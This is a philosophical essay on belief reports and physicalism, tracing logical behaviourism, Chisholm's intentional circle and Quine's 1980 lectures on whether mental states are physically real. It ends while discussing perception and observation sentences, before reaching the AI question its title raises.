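# Belief and desire in a physical world: Quine's 1980 lectures, rival accounts, and whether AI systems have propositional attitudes

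## What belief reports say, and why physicalists find them hard to explain

People usually explain what someone did by saying what she believed and wanted, as in "She took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry." Philosophers use the term *propositional attitudes* for states, such as believing, wanting and fearing, that speakers report with a *content clause*, which says what someone believes, wants or fears. In the example, "it would rain" is a content clause with the "that" left out. "Wanted to stay dry" also fits the pattern if one rewrites it as "wanted it to be true that she stayed dry".

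The words for reporting attitudes, such as "believes", "wants", "intends" and "perceives that", make up the *intentional vocabulary*. "Intentional" is a Scholastic term that the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano revived for the way a mental state is about something, as the belief in the example is about the weather. This sense of the word has little to do with doing things on purpose.

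We can also use such explanations to predict what people will do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at this evening's party. Anyone who knows this can predict that Jay won't go, even if they know nothing about Jay's brain.

*Physicalism* is the view that there is no difference, mental or otherwise, without a physical difference. If one woman believes that it will rain and her neighbour does not, the two must differ physically, perhaps in their brains or in what has happened to them. W. V. Quine (1908–2000), the Harvard philosopher and logician who worked on this problem for decades, held that nothing happens in the world, "not the flicker of a thought, without some redistribution of micro-physical states" (quoted in Verhaegh, *Mental States are like Diseases*). A physicalist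 must therefore explain what makes it true that the woman believes it will rain. But "believes" is not a word of physics or physiology, and it is not obvious which physical facts it corresponds to.

Belief reports are also odd because they can be true even when the things they mention don't exist. Roderick Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, observed that Diogenes cannot sit in his tub unless there is a tub, but he can look for an honest man even if there are no honest men. Similarly, James can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are any.

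Another oddity of belief reports is that replacing a name with a description of the same person can make a true report false. Eisenhower, who was in command in 1944, was the man who would succeed Truman as president. If we put that description in place of his name in "Eisenhower was in command", the sentence stays true. A context is *extensional* if replacing a term with another for the same thing never changes the sentence's truth or falsity. But the same swap makes Chisholm's example, "Most of us knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command", false, because people in 1944 did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. A context where the swap can do this is *opaque*, and both "knows that" and "believes that" create such contexts. Chisholm thought that one could describe everything merely physical without using sentences of these odd kinds. If he was right, belief reports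 differ in logic as well as vocabulary from anything a physicalist would like to use to explain them.

### Four things a physicalist might promise

A *mental primitive* is a mental term that a theory uses without explaining it in non-mental terms. Physicalists promise to explain belief without mental primitives, and the promise can mean at least four different things. From the most demanding to the least:

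1. Each mental term has a translation into non-mental terms. "She believes that it will rain" would then mean the same as some sentence, perhaps a very long one, about her body, her behaviour and her surroundings.
2. Each mental kind matches a physical kind. All those who believe that it will rain, and nobody else, would share some physically describable condition, even if the words for the belief and the words for the condition differ in meaning. This is *type identity*.
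3. Each single mental state is some physical state. Her belief this morning is one physical state and her neighbour's is another, and the two states may share no physical feature that marks out believers in rain. This is *token identity*.
4. The physical facts settle the mental facts. Two people alike in every physical respect, history and surroundings included, would believe and want the same things.

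The demand that physical facts settle mental facts is simply physicalism as defined above, so no physicalist can drop it. Translation, type identity and token identity are further claims, and physicalists disagree about them. (The ranking is a little loose at the bottom. Someone could say that every belief is a brain state and still, without contradicting himself, let two physically identical people differ in belief. Few physicalists would want to.)

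It matters which promise is at stake, because an argument can defeat one without defeating the others. Even if nobody can translate belief talk into physical talk, for example, beliefs may still be brain states. The earliest attempt considered here was to provide such a translation.

### Logical behaviourism and the circle

In "The Logical Analysis of Psychology" (1935), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions that would verify it, so two sentences mean the same if they are true and false in the same conditions. We would verify "Paul has a toothache", for example, by observing that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, that he utters the words "I have a toothache" when asked what the matter is, and that he has a decayed tooth with exposed pulp. Hempel concluded that the sentence about pain is shorthand for a set of sentences describing conditions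 like these, and that it can be translated without loss into a sentence with only physical concepts. He did not deny that minds exist, but he thought the question whether they "really" exist was a pseudo-problem, since mental words, used properly, only abbreviate physical statements.

This is *logical behaviourism*, also called analytical behaviourism. In its general form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism, it is the view that the idea of a mental state is the idea of a disposition to behave in one way rather than another.

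Belief is harder for the theory than toothache, because an observer can examine a tooth but has nothing comparable to examine for a belief. Translating "She believes that it will rain" as "She takes an umbrella when she goes out" works only if she wants to stay dry. A woman who loves walking in the rain may hold the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. If we add the condition "if she wants to stay dry", the translation contains a mental word, "wants", which needs translating too. The obvious candidate for "She wants to stay dry" is "She takes an umbrella if she believes that it will rain", which brings back belief. Each translation needs the other, because what a belief makes someone do depends on what she wants, and what a want makes her do depends on what she believes. The toothache translation has a similar problem, since Paul says "I have a toothache" only if he understood the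 question and wants to give an honest answer.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on behaviourism lists an objection called "The Intentional Circle". Peter Geach (1957) pressed it in *Mental Acts, Their Content and their Object*, as did Chisholm the same year in *Perceiving*. Chisholm argued it more patiently, going through the available definitions and finding that each reintroduced a mental word.

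R. B. Braithwaite, for instance, had suggested in 1946 that a man believes something if, given his "springs of action" (his wants, motives and drives), he will act in a way that tends to satisfy them if the belief is true. This defines belief in terms of desire, so desire still needs a definition. Chisholm also gave a counterexample. He imagined people who correctly believe that the water is deep at the foot of Niagara Falls, wish to survive a trip over the falls, and act on both. Their action does not tend to satisfy the wish, so the definition wrongly implies that they lack the belief.

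Chisholm thought the best hope lay with expectation, which looks simpler than belief. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Perhaps this means that he is in a bodily state that her arrival would "fulfil" or her failure to arrive would "disrupt", and one could hope to explain both words in terms of reinforcement and shock. But if Jones meets his aunt and takes her for somebody else, the state goes unfulfilled, so the definition must include that he *perceives* that she is his aunt. If he is at the railway station but believes it is the bus terminal, meeting her may surprise him, so the definition must also include something about what he believes. If he does not much care about his aunt, one must add that he is looking for her, and even then some stronger desire may get in the way. With these additions, the definition of "expects" contains most of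 the vocabulary it was meant to replace.

Explaining belief through language does not help either. Suppose that to believe in unicorns is, roughly, to be ready to utter sentences with a word that refers to unicorns. We then have to explain what makes a word refer to unicorns. Rudolf Carnap had proposed that what a word picks out for a speaker depends on the condition an object must meet before the speaker is willing to apply the word to it. Chisholm replied with the example of Karl, a German speaker who mistakes a fox for a dog and answers yes to the question "Hund?". By Carnap's definition, the fox then meets the condition for "Hund". The natural repair is to say that Karl must *believe* that the object meets the condition, but belief is what the theory was meant to explain. Carnap later conceded that one should define what a word designates in terms of what its users believe.

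Chisholm's argument falls short of proof, and he claimed only "some justification" for his conclusion until somebody carried out one of the programmes he had criticised. He also allowed that a few simple expectancies of infants and animals might turn out to be definable. Later physicalists exploited a gap in the argument. Although the circularity defeats attempts to translate mental words one at a time, it does not obviously rule out defining belief and desire together, by the pattern of causes and effects in which both take part.

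Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, thinks a different objection to logical behaviourism is the most telling. If Brad's jealousy just is his tendency to behave jealously, it cannot also cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself. This will not persuade those followers of Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe who denied that reasons are causes, but most philosophers of action now think that beliefs and desires cause what people do.

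Hempel had given up strict translation before Geach and Chisholm wrote. In a 1947 footnote he called his old view "too restrictive" and asked only that each psychological hypothesis have some physical test conditions, which need not cover everything it claims. As Verhaegh explains, Quine thought even this requirement too strong. In Quine's view, most sentences can be tested only in groups, so neither physics nor psychology can give each sentence its own set of tests.

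### The Brentano–Chisholm thesis and Quine's double standard

Chisholm drew a general claim from the failure of these definitions, and offered it as a restatement of one of Brentano's. He claimed that we can describe what is merely physical without intentional sentences, but that to describe believing, wanting or perceiving we must use either intentional sentences or special terms that we need for nothing else. The clause about special terms is there because someone could avoid intentional sentences by inventing vocabulary. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, a psychologist could say that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", which passes Chisholm's tests for being non-intentional. But nobody needs the term "deer-inclusive" except to talk about what people take to be deer.

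The *Brentano–Chisholm thesis* is that one cannot explain intentional vocabulary in any other vocabulary. Brentano should not get sole credit for it. In *Brentano's Thesis*, Moran (1996) argues that Brentano himself never held that mental events are irreducible to physical ones or that materialism is false. In *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis*, Sanford distinguishes two claims: that all and only psychological sentences are intentional, and that no intentional psychological sentence is equivalent to a non-intentional one. Sanford finds that some of Chisholm's definitions would undermine the second claim, because they let a sentence count as intentional when its negation does not, but thinks a revised criterion can fix this. The second claim is the one that should worry physicalists, because it counts directly against translating intentional psychological sentences into non-intentional ones.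 It does not count against token identity, the view that each particular mental event is a physical event.

Quine accepted the thesis. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) reached it by asking what people do when they report one another's words. Quoting a man directly is almost like reporting a bird call. But to report *that* he said or believes something, the ascriber (the person making the report) imagines herself into his state of mind and then says what comes naturally to her there, in her own language. Quine called this "an essentially dramatic act". How far her words may differ from his depends on why she is reporting him, and Quine thought that in many cases no one can say whether the report is true, even knowing all the circumstances. People do the same when they ascribe beliefs to a mouse, which has no words.

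Some reports are easier to explain. Leaving aside liars and animals, Quine was willing to read "He believes there is a rabbit there" as roughly meaning that the man would, if asked, assent to some sentence linked to the same sensory stimulation for him as "There's a rabbit" is for us. This reading also offers an answer to the problem of Karl's fox, because Quine matched whole sentences by stimulation rather than by the objects present, and a fox that looks like a dog stimulates the eye much as a dog would.

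Quine had argued that a linguist could know all of a people's dispositions to speak and still have more than one equally good way of translating their terms. He called this the *indeterminacy* of translation. If there were always a definite fact about what a speaker believes, his word would mean "rabbit" if and only if he was disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believed to be rabbits, and the translation would be definite. So if translation is indeterminate, belief is too. For Quine the irreducibility of the intentional vocabulary and the indeterminacy of translation were "of a piece". A reader who rejects the indeterminacy of translation therefore loses Quine's main reason for distrusting belief, but not Chisholm's reasons for thinking it irreducible.

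In section 45 Quine says that Brentano's thesis may show either that intentional idioms are indispensable and there should be an autonomous science of intention, or "the baselessness of intentional idioms and the emptiness of a science of intention". He chooses the second conclusion and says that Brentano did not. Belief talk, taken at face value, requires there to be correct translations that aren't determined by everything people are disposed to say, and Quine saw little scientific gain in supposing that there are any. A physicalist who accepts indeterminacy has some reason to agree. If the physical facts leave two assignments of belief equally good, and the physical facts settle all the facts there are, then no fact makes one assignment right rather than the other.

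Quine proposed a double standard for the idioms of belief and desire. He allowed them in daily use, and for clearing up verbal puzzles or making deductions easier, but excluded them when "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality". That stricter idiom keeps only direct quotation and "the physical constitution and behavior of organisms". It excludes even the reports about rabbits that can be paraphrased in physical terms, because the paraphrase makes them unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes the strict idiom as an idealised restatement of all our best knowledge that is extensional throughout, uses physicalistic predicates, and has only physical objects and sets in its ontology.

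Quine granted that attitude talk is "here to stay", and it does help us predict where Jay will spend the evening. It is hard to see why a vocabulary that works so well should have no part in the true description of things. Quine had the beginnings of an answer in 1960. Much attitude talk is about things like rabbits and rain, where it is plainly empirical, and he suggested that this may be partly why people use the rest so confidently. That might explain their confidence, but it does not explain why the rest so often works.

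### The 1980 lectures

Quine came back to the problem twenty years later, in the Immanuel Kant Lectures, which he gave at Stanford from 4 to 14 February 1980. Modelling his question on one of Kant's, he asked how people build an elaborate theory of the external world and of other minds from only the sporadic triggering of their sensory receptors. According to Nunez (2023), in *Science and Sensibilia, by W. V. Quine*, a review of the English edition, the first of the four lectures considers the prospects for reducing mental notions to physical descriptions, and the third goes from perceiving to believing. The second lecture is about reference and logic, and the fourth is about what exists.

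Quine's tone in the 1980 lectures is softer than in *Word and Object*. He now judged whether a mental state is physically genuine by whether a reasonably short physiological description would pick it out. For many mental terms, including belief, he endorsed Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, which is token identity without type identity. Verhaegh counts the first lecture among Quine's most detailed discussions of behaviourism in psychology, a subject on which Quine otherwise published very little.

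An Italian edition of the lectures appeared in 1987, and a German one, which H. G. Callaway translated and introduced, in 2003. The English edition, which Robert Sinclair edited together with five interpretive essays, came out only in 2019, nineteen years after Quine's death. Quine adapted its title, *Science and Sensibilia*, from *Sense and Sensibilia*, the title of J. L. Austin's lectures on perception.

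## Quine's test for whether a mental state is physically real

In the first lecture of *Science and Sensibilia*, Quine (1980) starts from human beings as animals in a physical world and argues against *dualism*, the view that minds exist in addition to bodies. If minds and bodies act on each other, nobody has plausibly explained how, and physicists would have to give up their conservation laws. If minds and bodies only run in parallel, mental and bodily states always occur together, and Quine sees no need for both.

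Quine argued that unless a dualist believes in disembodied spirits, he must agree that whenever a woman is anxious, her body is also in some state. He can describe that state as the state of accompanying an anxious mind. But then he can leave out the mind and use the word "anxious" for the bodily state, and Quine asked who would know the difference.

A dualist could reply that his anxiety has a feel that he thinks no bodily state could have. The renaming shows that we can record who is anxious, and when, without mentioning minds. It doesn't show that anxiety is nothing more than a bodily state. Quine relied on William of Ockham's advice not to multiply entities needlessly for that further claim.

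That left a choice between an entirely mental world and an entirely physical one. Quine readily chose the physical one. Physical theories let people predict and manipulate nature, whereas the stream of experience would be unmanageable if people did not organise it by thinking about bodies. He thought even memory depends on this, since "raw sense data do not keep".

Quine's German translator, Callaway (2003, *The Esoteric Quine?*), thinks Quine left out the option of treating psychology as a science with its own concepts and generalisations, like biology. Biologists' generalisations are consistent with the laws of physics, but nobody has derived them all from physics, and perhaps nobody ever will.

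### The belief that the author of the Iliad was blind

Renaming is easy for the dualist because he thinks he already knows what anxiety or belief is, so he can pick out the bodily state as the one that accompanies it. This doesn't tell a physicalist who does not take belief for granted which bodily state that is, or whether there is one. If it is an objective fact whether someone holds a given belief, the physicalist will grant that some bodily state goes with it, however obscure. But for many beliefs, he can doubt that there is such a fact.

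Quine's example is the belief that the author of the Iliad was blind. He chose it because its content makes perfectly good sense, whereas with a belief such as Transubstantiation, the trouble may lie in the doctrine rather than in the notion of believing it.

Suppose a woman is disposed to say "Yes" whenever someone asks whether the author of the Iliad was blind. Quine allowed that this disposition is a physical state, some lasting condition of her nerves, but denied that it is the belief that the author was blind. A student may say "Yes" only because he knows his examiner likes the theory. A scholar who believes it may say "No" to keep her discovery secret until she publishes. So the disposition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the belief.

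It is hard to say what else sets the believers apart. Someone who believes it will rain may take an umbrella, but little that people do, apart from talking, depends on whether they believe an ancient poet could see. Quine also found it hard to imagine a plausible neural difference between believers and non-believers. A *mentalist*, who takes mental states as given, will say the difference is the belief itself, but Quine replied that this begs the question.

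Callaway agrees that the belief must consist in more than a disposition to assent to one sentence, and suggests checking how it fits with the person's other beliefs. Someone who believes that the poet was blind from birth, for example, should doubt that he wrote out the poem in his own hand and be puzzled by a report that he was a keen archer. This is a better check than a single "Yes", because a pretender would have to keep many answers consistent. But a good pretender could do that, and two sincere believers might connect the belief with different things. So Callaway's check gives better evidence of who holds the belief, but it doesn't identify a physical condition that the believers share.

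### How people learn words for private states

Quine did not think all mental words had this problem, and he explained the difference by how people learn them. Someone sees a child's joyful face, or sees something nice happen to her, and uses the word "joy". After another lesson or two, the child applies the word to her own later states because they feel similar, even when she shows no outward sign of them. But she could not have learned the word without outward signs to begin with. Quine took this to be essentially Wittgenstein's point about private language.

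Quine described mental words as anchored in the physical world by the public cases in which people learn them, and thought that control lapses when the anchor lines get too long. Parents can correct a child who says "joy" when she is obviously miserable, but nobody can correct her in the same way about a feeling she does not show. Her use of the word may therefore drift away from other people's without anyone noticing. Other mental words are even harder to correct, because people learn them only through their relations to mental words they learned earlier. These later words have no public criteria of their own, and any uncertainty in the earlier words carries over to them.

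This account relies on felt similarity, which is itself a mental notion. Quine acknowledged this but called felt similarity "mentalism at its best" because experimenters can test for it in people and other animals. They reward a response to one stimulus, penalise the same response to a second, and then present a third. If the subject responds to the third, then for that subject it is more similar to the first than to the second. Similarity by this test depends on more than how alike the stimulation is. A square seen from two angles casts two differently shaped images on the eye, but the two views test as much more similar than the same two shapes drawn on paper and seen head on. Because similar effects suggest similar causes, Quine expected experiences that are similar by this test to have similar neural mechanisms.

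Quine thought it far too restrictive to admit only those mental words that have full behavioural criteria. A strict physicalist might do so because these words would all stand for dispositions to behave, and some physical mechanism must lie behind each disposition. Quine compared this restriction with the physicist Percy Bridgman's demand for operational definitions, that is, that scientists define every concept by the operations they use to measure it.

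In the online typescript, Quine next says that we don't have to depend on behavioural criteria to support the mental terms we keep, but in the version that Verhaegh quotes, he says that we do. Verhaegh's version fits the rest of the sentence better, since Quine goes on to say "but that support is a matter of degree". On either wording, Quine wanted some behavioural constraint on mental terms but rejected the demand for complete criteria. Near the end of the lecture, he says that the more perceptual criteria a term has, the better, but that scientists may accept a term that lacks them if it helps to make a theory simple and explanatory.

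### Solubility, diseases and the vapors

People could tell that sugar was soluble long before anyone understood its microscopic structure, because they could watch it dissolve in water. Dissolving is only the sign of solubility, and a sugar lump in a dry cupboard is soluble too. Quine thought that behaviour is related to mental states in the same way. He held that a mental state is "if anything a state of nerves" rather than a pattern of behaviour, and that behaviour helps us say which state we mean while its mechanism is still unknown.

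Unlike most mental states, however, solubility has a mechanism that scientists now understand, and putting something in water was always a very reliable test for it. Quine therefore offered diseases as a closer comparison. Doctors can diagnose a disease by its signs before anyone has found the germ. They rely heavily on what patients tell them, as we do when finding out about people's mental states, and they often get it wrong.

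Doctors used to diagnose "the vapors" in patients, often women, who were faint, nervous or low in spirits. The complaints were real, but Quine held that the vapors were not a disease, because the cases had no single germ or other "uniform causal mechanism" in common. He suspected that the belief that the poet of the Iliad was blind might be a similar case. Some people do say this, argue for it and write it in exams, but there may be no single condition behind all this that deserves to be called a belief.

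Quine used the disease comparison often after 1980. Verhaegh points out that Hilary Putnam had used it in 1957 and 1963 to argue for a view much more favorable to mental states, and that Quine never credited him.

### The test, and a trick for passing it

By Quine's standard, a mental state or event is physically genuine if it is "specifiable strictly by physiological description". He added that this description, presumably neurological, must not use mental terms. As worded, the standard is only a sufficient condition, but he went on to use it as a necessary one too.

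Quine used "specifiable" to mean only that the description exists, whether or not neurologists can give it now or ever will. It exists in the way that a very long number exists even if nobody has written it down or thought of it. For Quine this was more than a loose analogy, because logicians can code any string of symbols as a single number, called its *Gödel number*. He was pleased that this removes the word "can" from the test. A claim about what someone could describe becomes a claim that a certain sequence of words exists, which fits the extensional language he wanted for science.

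Quine said less about what counts as physiological language. It may include logic and perhaps mathematics, but no "irreducibly mentalistic terms".

One can apply the test to a single event or to a kind. Whatever is going on in one scholar this morning as she thinks about the Iliad may have a neurological description, but there may still be no such description that picks out everyone who believes that the poet was blind, and nobody else. The Iliad example is about the kind, and Quine noticed a difficulty in applying the test to it.

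A sufficiently detailed physiological description of any stretch of a person's life will presumably distinguish that stretch from every other, in that life or any other. If the descriptions of all the stretches during which people believe that the author of the Iliad was blind are joined with "or", the result is very long but finite, contains only physiological terms, and picks out exactly those stretches. Quine and his audience could not have compiled it, since they had no intelligible general way of telling which stretches to include. But the mentalist thinks there is a fact about which ones belong, and the test requires only that the description exist, so he can claim that the belief passes.

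The trick also works for the vapors and for a collection of life stretches chosen at random. Allowing it would make the test useless, because everything would pass.

Quine proposed to run "rough shod" over this obstacle by requiring the unwritten description to be "reasonably concise". It may contain some "or"s but may not reach "astronomical lengths".

### What the limit on length does

A small calculation, which is not in Quine's lecture, shows how much the repair rules out. Suppose there are only 1,000 stretches of life. A grouping either includes or excludes each of them, so there are 2^1000 possible groupings. In its most compact form, the either-or trick puts the stretches in a fixed order and describes every grouping with a string of 1,000 binary digits, using 1 for each stretch that is included and 0 for each that is excluded.

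Now allow only descriptions of at most 200 binary digits. There is one string with no digits, there are two with one digit, four with two, and so on, so the number of descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^200 = 2^201 − 1.

Each description picks out at most one grouping, so fewer than 2^201 of the 2^1000 groupings can have a description that short. That is less than one in 2^799, or roughly one in 10^240. Almost every grouping fails, and one that passes must have some pattern that allows a short description in the language.

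The limit also distinguishes a list from a mechanism. An either-or list grows with each new believer and contains no information about anyone not yet on it. If all the believers shared a neural mechanism, a single description of it would cover them and any new believer without getting longer.

But the calculation gives only the number of groupings that can have short descriptions. Which groupings have them depends on the words the language starts with. Quine called the trick "Goodmanesque" after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose best-known example shows the problem. Goodman's word "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Explaining "grue" in English takes a sentence, but so would explaining "green" in a language that started with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Similarly, someone could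 shorten the description of the belief to one word by adding a word for exactly those stretches of life on the mentalist's list.

Quine could forbid this by insisting on the vocabulary that physiologists actually use, or would use in a finished physiology. That restriction is reasonable, but it means that whether a state is "physically genuine" depends partly on which groupings physiologists have found worth naming. Quine also didn't say how long is too long, so there will be borderline cases.

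### Money and unemployment

Some legitimate things seem to have no short physical description. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor argued against the view that all true theories in the special sciences, such as psychology and economics, should eventually reduce to physics. Reductionism had successes, such as the molecular theory of heat, but Fodor observed that scientists had founded new specialised disciplines at least as often as they had reduced old ones to physics.

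A reduction of economics would have to match each economic kind with a physical kind. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a "Special Science"*, retells Fodor's example of monetary exchange. Every such exchange is a physical event, but one person hands over wampum (shell beads), another hands over dollar bills, and a third signs a check. These events have nothing interesting in common physically, yet economists can generalise about them, as in Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. A physical description that covered every exchange would be an enormous list of alternatives joined by "or".

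This is the sort of list that Quine met in the either-or trick, but Fodor drew a different conclusion from it, that economists group events in ways physicists have no use for. He saw nothing wrong with that, since nobody dismisses money as unreal the way they dismiss the vapors, even though neither has a single mechanism behind it.

Quine's test covers only mental states, so it did not commit him to rejecting money, and he readily accepted concepts of this sort. In an interview from the 1990s that Verhaegh quotes, Quine said that economists can formulate the concept of unemployment without reducing it to the behaviour of individual people, and that such a reduction would be "unproductive and chaotic". In 1989 he had similarly said that psychologists care that the rat runs the maze, whichever muscles it flexes and whichever neurons fire, and that attending to the anatomy would hide the regularity.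 But if the lack of a short physical description does not count against unemployment, it is unclear why it should count against belief.

One possible answer is that money and unemployment have public criteria. A shopkeeper and a customer can usually agree on whether the customer has paid, and statisticians have rules for whom to count as unemployed. Quine's complaint about the Iliad belief was partly that it had hardly any such criteria. This seems to me the better half of his case, but it doesn't help him against belief in general, since the belief that it will rain has plenty of public signs. Statisticians also normally count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and "looking for" is one of the words Chisholm used to illustrate what is odd about the mental. So someone who keeps the term "unemployment" can't easily dismiss wanting a job as unreal.

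Quine gave another answer in a paper on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, written the same year as the lectures. He said that we can tolerate mental terms, as we tolerate "electron", if they make our whole theory of the world simpler and more coherent. Verhaegh takes this to be Quine's real standard for accepting a mental term. By that standard, belief might be acceptable even without a short physiological description, since Quine granted that social scientists and ordinary people cannot do without the concept. He still left belief out of his strictest account of what exists.

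The test also treats physiology and psychology unevenly. Quine let physiologists use their own groupings freely but required psychologists to match theirs to the physiologists'. Yet Elffers reports that Fodor counted physics as the only basic science, which makes physiology a special science too. "Neuron" may have no short description in the language of particle physics. Callaway similarly says that what Quine calls physicalistic goes beyond anything in physics proper.

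The safest reading of Quine's test is therefore that it tests whether a mental kind is also a physiological kind. If the belief about the Iliad fails, the people who hold it share no neural condition that one could describe briefly. This doesn't show that nobody holds the belief, just as Fodor's example doesn't show that nobody has ever paid for anything.

### Quine's moderate behaviourism

Quine did not need to settle the status of belief for his lectures. He expected perception, expectation, action and pleasure to be central to neurology, unlike "thinking about Vienna" or the belief about the Iliad. He traced the path from perception to science by studying what people say. What someone will assent to is an imperfect guide to what he believes, but Quine thought it would serve "pretty well as a substitute".

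This sounds like behaviourism, and Quine did call himself a behaviourist. According to Verhaegh's *The Behaviorisms of Skinner and Quine*, he took up the view as a student in 1929–30, when he read the psychologist John B. Watson for a college course. He met the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, later a close friend, more than three years afterwards. But Verhaegh argues that by 1980 Quine was neither a logical behaviourist like the early Hempel nor a behaviourist of Skinner's kind. Unlike the logical behaviourists, he accepted mental terms if they contributed to a theory as a whole, and did not require each sentence containing them to be translated into sentences about behaviour.

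The contrast with Skinner is subtler. Skinner did not deny that people have inner states, but he thought that mentioning them explains nothing. If we are told that a man stole a loaf because he was hungry, we still have to find out what external conditions made him hungry, and Skinner thought those conditions would explain the theft by themselves. Quine argued in much the same way against meanings. He thought that saying people understand a word because they grasp its meaning is like saying opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

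However, Quine looked to the nervous system, rather than to a history of rewards and external conditions, for the final explanation of what people do. We learn from behaviour what needs explaining, and mental states "are manifested by" behaviour but do not consist of it.

Two reviewers of the 2019 edition doubt that this settles the matter. Nunez points out that Verhaegh sorts behaviourists by their arguments against mental entities rather than by the explanations they prefer. Since Quine's arguments resemble Skinner's, Nunez thinks Quine should count as the same sort of behaviourist. But Quine and Skinner disagreed about more than where to look for explanations. If hunger is a state of the nerves, and such states explain the theft, then hunger is not redundant in the way Skinner claimed.

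Tuboly (2019), in *Quine*, suggests that Quine may still be an *ontological* behaviourist, someone who denies that there are mental entities or identifies them with something non-mental. Quine identified each mental state with a bodily one, so the label fits in that broad sense, but it would also fit any physicalist who thinks that beliefs are brain states. Watson's version was narrower, since he identified thinking with small movements of the larynx. Quine wrote to Callaway in 1989 that perhaps he had never qualified as a behaviourist.

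In the first lecture, Quine also spoke favourably of introspection, which strict behaviourists distrusted. People find by introspection that they are aware of many things without showing it, and he called it a source of "privileged data". He knew that it often misleads, and advised using it with mental terms that often have behavioural signs too. Used carefully, it can suggest hypotheses to test experimentally.

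Janssen-Lauret (2019), in *Quine, Ontology, and Physicalism*, finds that Quine had dropped this role for introspection by *Pursuit of Truth* (1990). She thinks it conflicted with his mature view that we know about things only through the roles they play in our best theories. Introspection, as philosophers usually understand it, would give each of us direct knowledge of our own mental states, whatever part they play in a theory.

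Nunez is less convinced, because he thinks introspection was never an important source of knowledge for Quine. The lecture supports Nunez. In it, Quine uses introspection as a source of hypotheses and to help explain how people extend words like "joy" to private cases, and neither use requires the kind of direct knowledge Janssen-Lauret describes. Dropping introspection would not change the specifiability test anyway, since the test depends on which physiological descriptions exist, not on how anyone comes to suspect that they do.

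## From perceiving that it is raining to believing that the earth rotates

Quine expected perception to pass his test and the belief about the Iliad to fail it. The third of the 1980 lectures, "The Forked Animal", moved from perception towards belief. Quine says in *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) that he took the earlier parts of the book's fourth chapter from this lecture. The book first appeared in 1990, but he rewrote its sections on propositional attitudes and anomalous monism for the 1992 edition, and by then some of his answers had changed.

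### Perceptual events and what makes them alike

Quine started from what he called *perceptual events*, which happen in a person's nervous system when light, sound or another outside force reaches her nerve endings and she becomes aware of something. Her awareness may show in a look of recognition or a startled movement, but Quine identified it with a feature of the neural event that neurologists could not yet explain.

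Quine put off the question of what she perceives. Philosophers such as Edmund Husserl and C. D. Broad had introduced special "intentional" objects of perception to solve puzzles about this, and Quine thought it easier to begin with the event alone.

Quine's test for similarity, which uses rewards and penalties, works best in a laboratory. Elsewhere, two very similar perceptions can lead to different behaviour, because behaviour also depends on what the person is doing. A man who smells fresh bread may go into the bakery before lunch but walk past it after lunch. Quine therefore said only that similar perceptual events have the same range of likely responses.

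Some standards of similarity must be innate, since no animal could learn anything without them. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever will press it again only if the lever looks much the same to it as before. Quine called this a "jungle law of induction", by which animals expect similar events to have similar outcomes.

Learning then changes the standards. A dog that has learned to salivate at the dinner bell responds to its sound as it would to the smell of meat, but it would be odd to call the sound and the smell similar. Quine borrowed the psychologist Roger Shepard's word *proximity* for this wider relation. A friend's voice likewise becomes proximate to the sight of her face once we have learned to recognise the voice.

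This makes it harder to infer a common neural mechanism from similar responses, although that inference was plausible for two views of the same square. The bell and the meat reach the dog through different senses, and their effects in its brain may have little in common except that training has connected both with salivation. The more a group of perceptual events depends on learning, the less its members need to resemble one another in other ways.

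Still, people mostly extend a word from one case to the next in the same way. Quine called this a "pre-established harmony" and attributed it to similar anatomy and to training in a shared environment. He thought nobody could learn words from anyone else without it.

### Martha teaches Tom to say "It's raining"

The first sentences children learn are *observation sentences*, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit". An observation sentence is true on some occasions and false on others, and anyone who knows the language and witnesses the occasion can tell at once whether it is true. "Men are mortal" is not an observation sentence, because its truth does not change with the occasion. Nor is "I have a headache", because other people present cannot see whether it is true.

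The boundary is vague. Someone who has always recognised swans without hesitation may not know what to say about his first black one. The boundary also depends on the community, since chemists may agree at once that hydrogen sulphide is escaping when others notice only a bad smell.

In the second lecture, Quine explained how children can learn observation sentences by *ostension*, or hearing them in the presence of what they report. A child learns "It's raining" as a whole, much as she learns "Milk", and connects it with certain kinds of stimulation. She does not yet need to know that "raining" is a separate word, or that it will later appear in sentences about the climate.

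Kemp (2024), in *Quine, evidence, and our science*, notes that Quine struggled to define observation sentences in a way that fitted his view of language as a social art. One source of trouble is that Quine defined a person's stimulation on an occasion as the set of her sensory receptors that fire then. No two people share any receptors, so a definition that requires them to undergo the same stimulation needs a further account of what "same" means.

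Teachers do not need to compare receptors. In "States of Mind", a 1985 paper that Verhaegh quotes, and again in *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine imagined Martha teaching Tom to say "It's raining". When Tom says the sentence or agrees to it, Martha encourages him if she sees that he is noticing the rain and discourages him if not.

Before Martha praises Tom for saying "It's raining", she has to judge that he perceives that it is raining, as well as check the weather. If he says it during a downpour while staring at the cat, and she praises him, he may learn to say it whenever he sees the cat. Quine did not insist that she have words for this judgment. He said that her mastery of the sentence "Tom perceives that it's raining" could be "virtual if not literal", but she must be able to tell when it is true.

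People therefore learn even the simplest sentences about the physical world from teachers who are judging what they perceive. Quine concluded that people must have had some command of "perceives that" for about as long as they have had language. According to Nunez, he held in the 1980 lecture that we can put "perceives that" between an observation sentence that names a person and one that reports something observable, and the result is also an observation sentence. For example, onlookers can usually agree on the spot whether Tom perceives that it is raining. By the same rule, a grandmother watching the lesson could report that Martha perceives that Tom perceives that it is raining, though onlookers would probably agree less readily on that.

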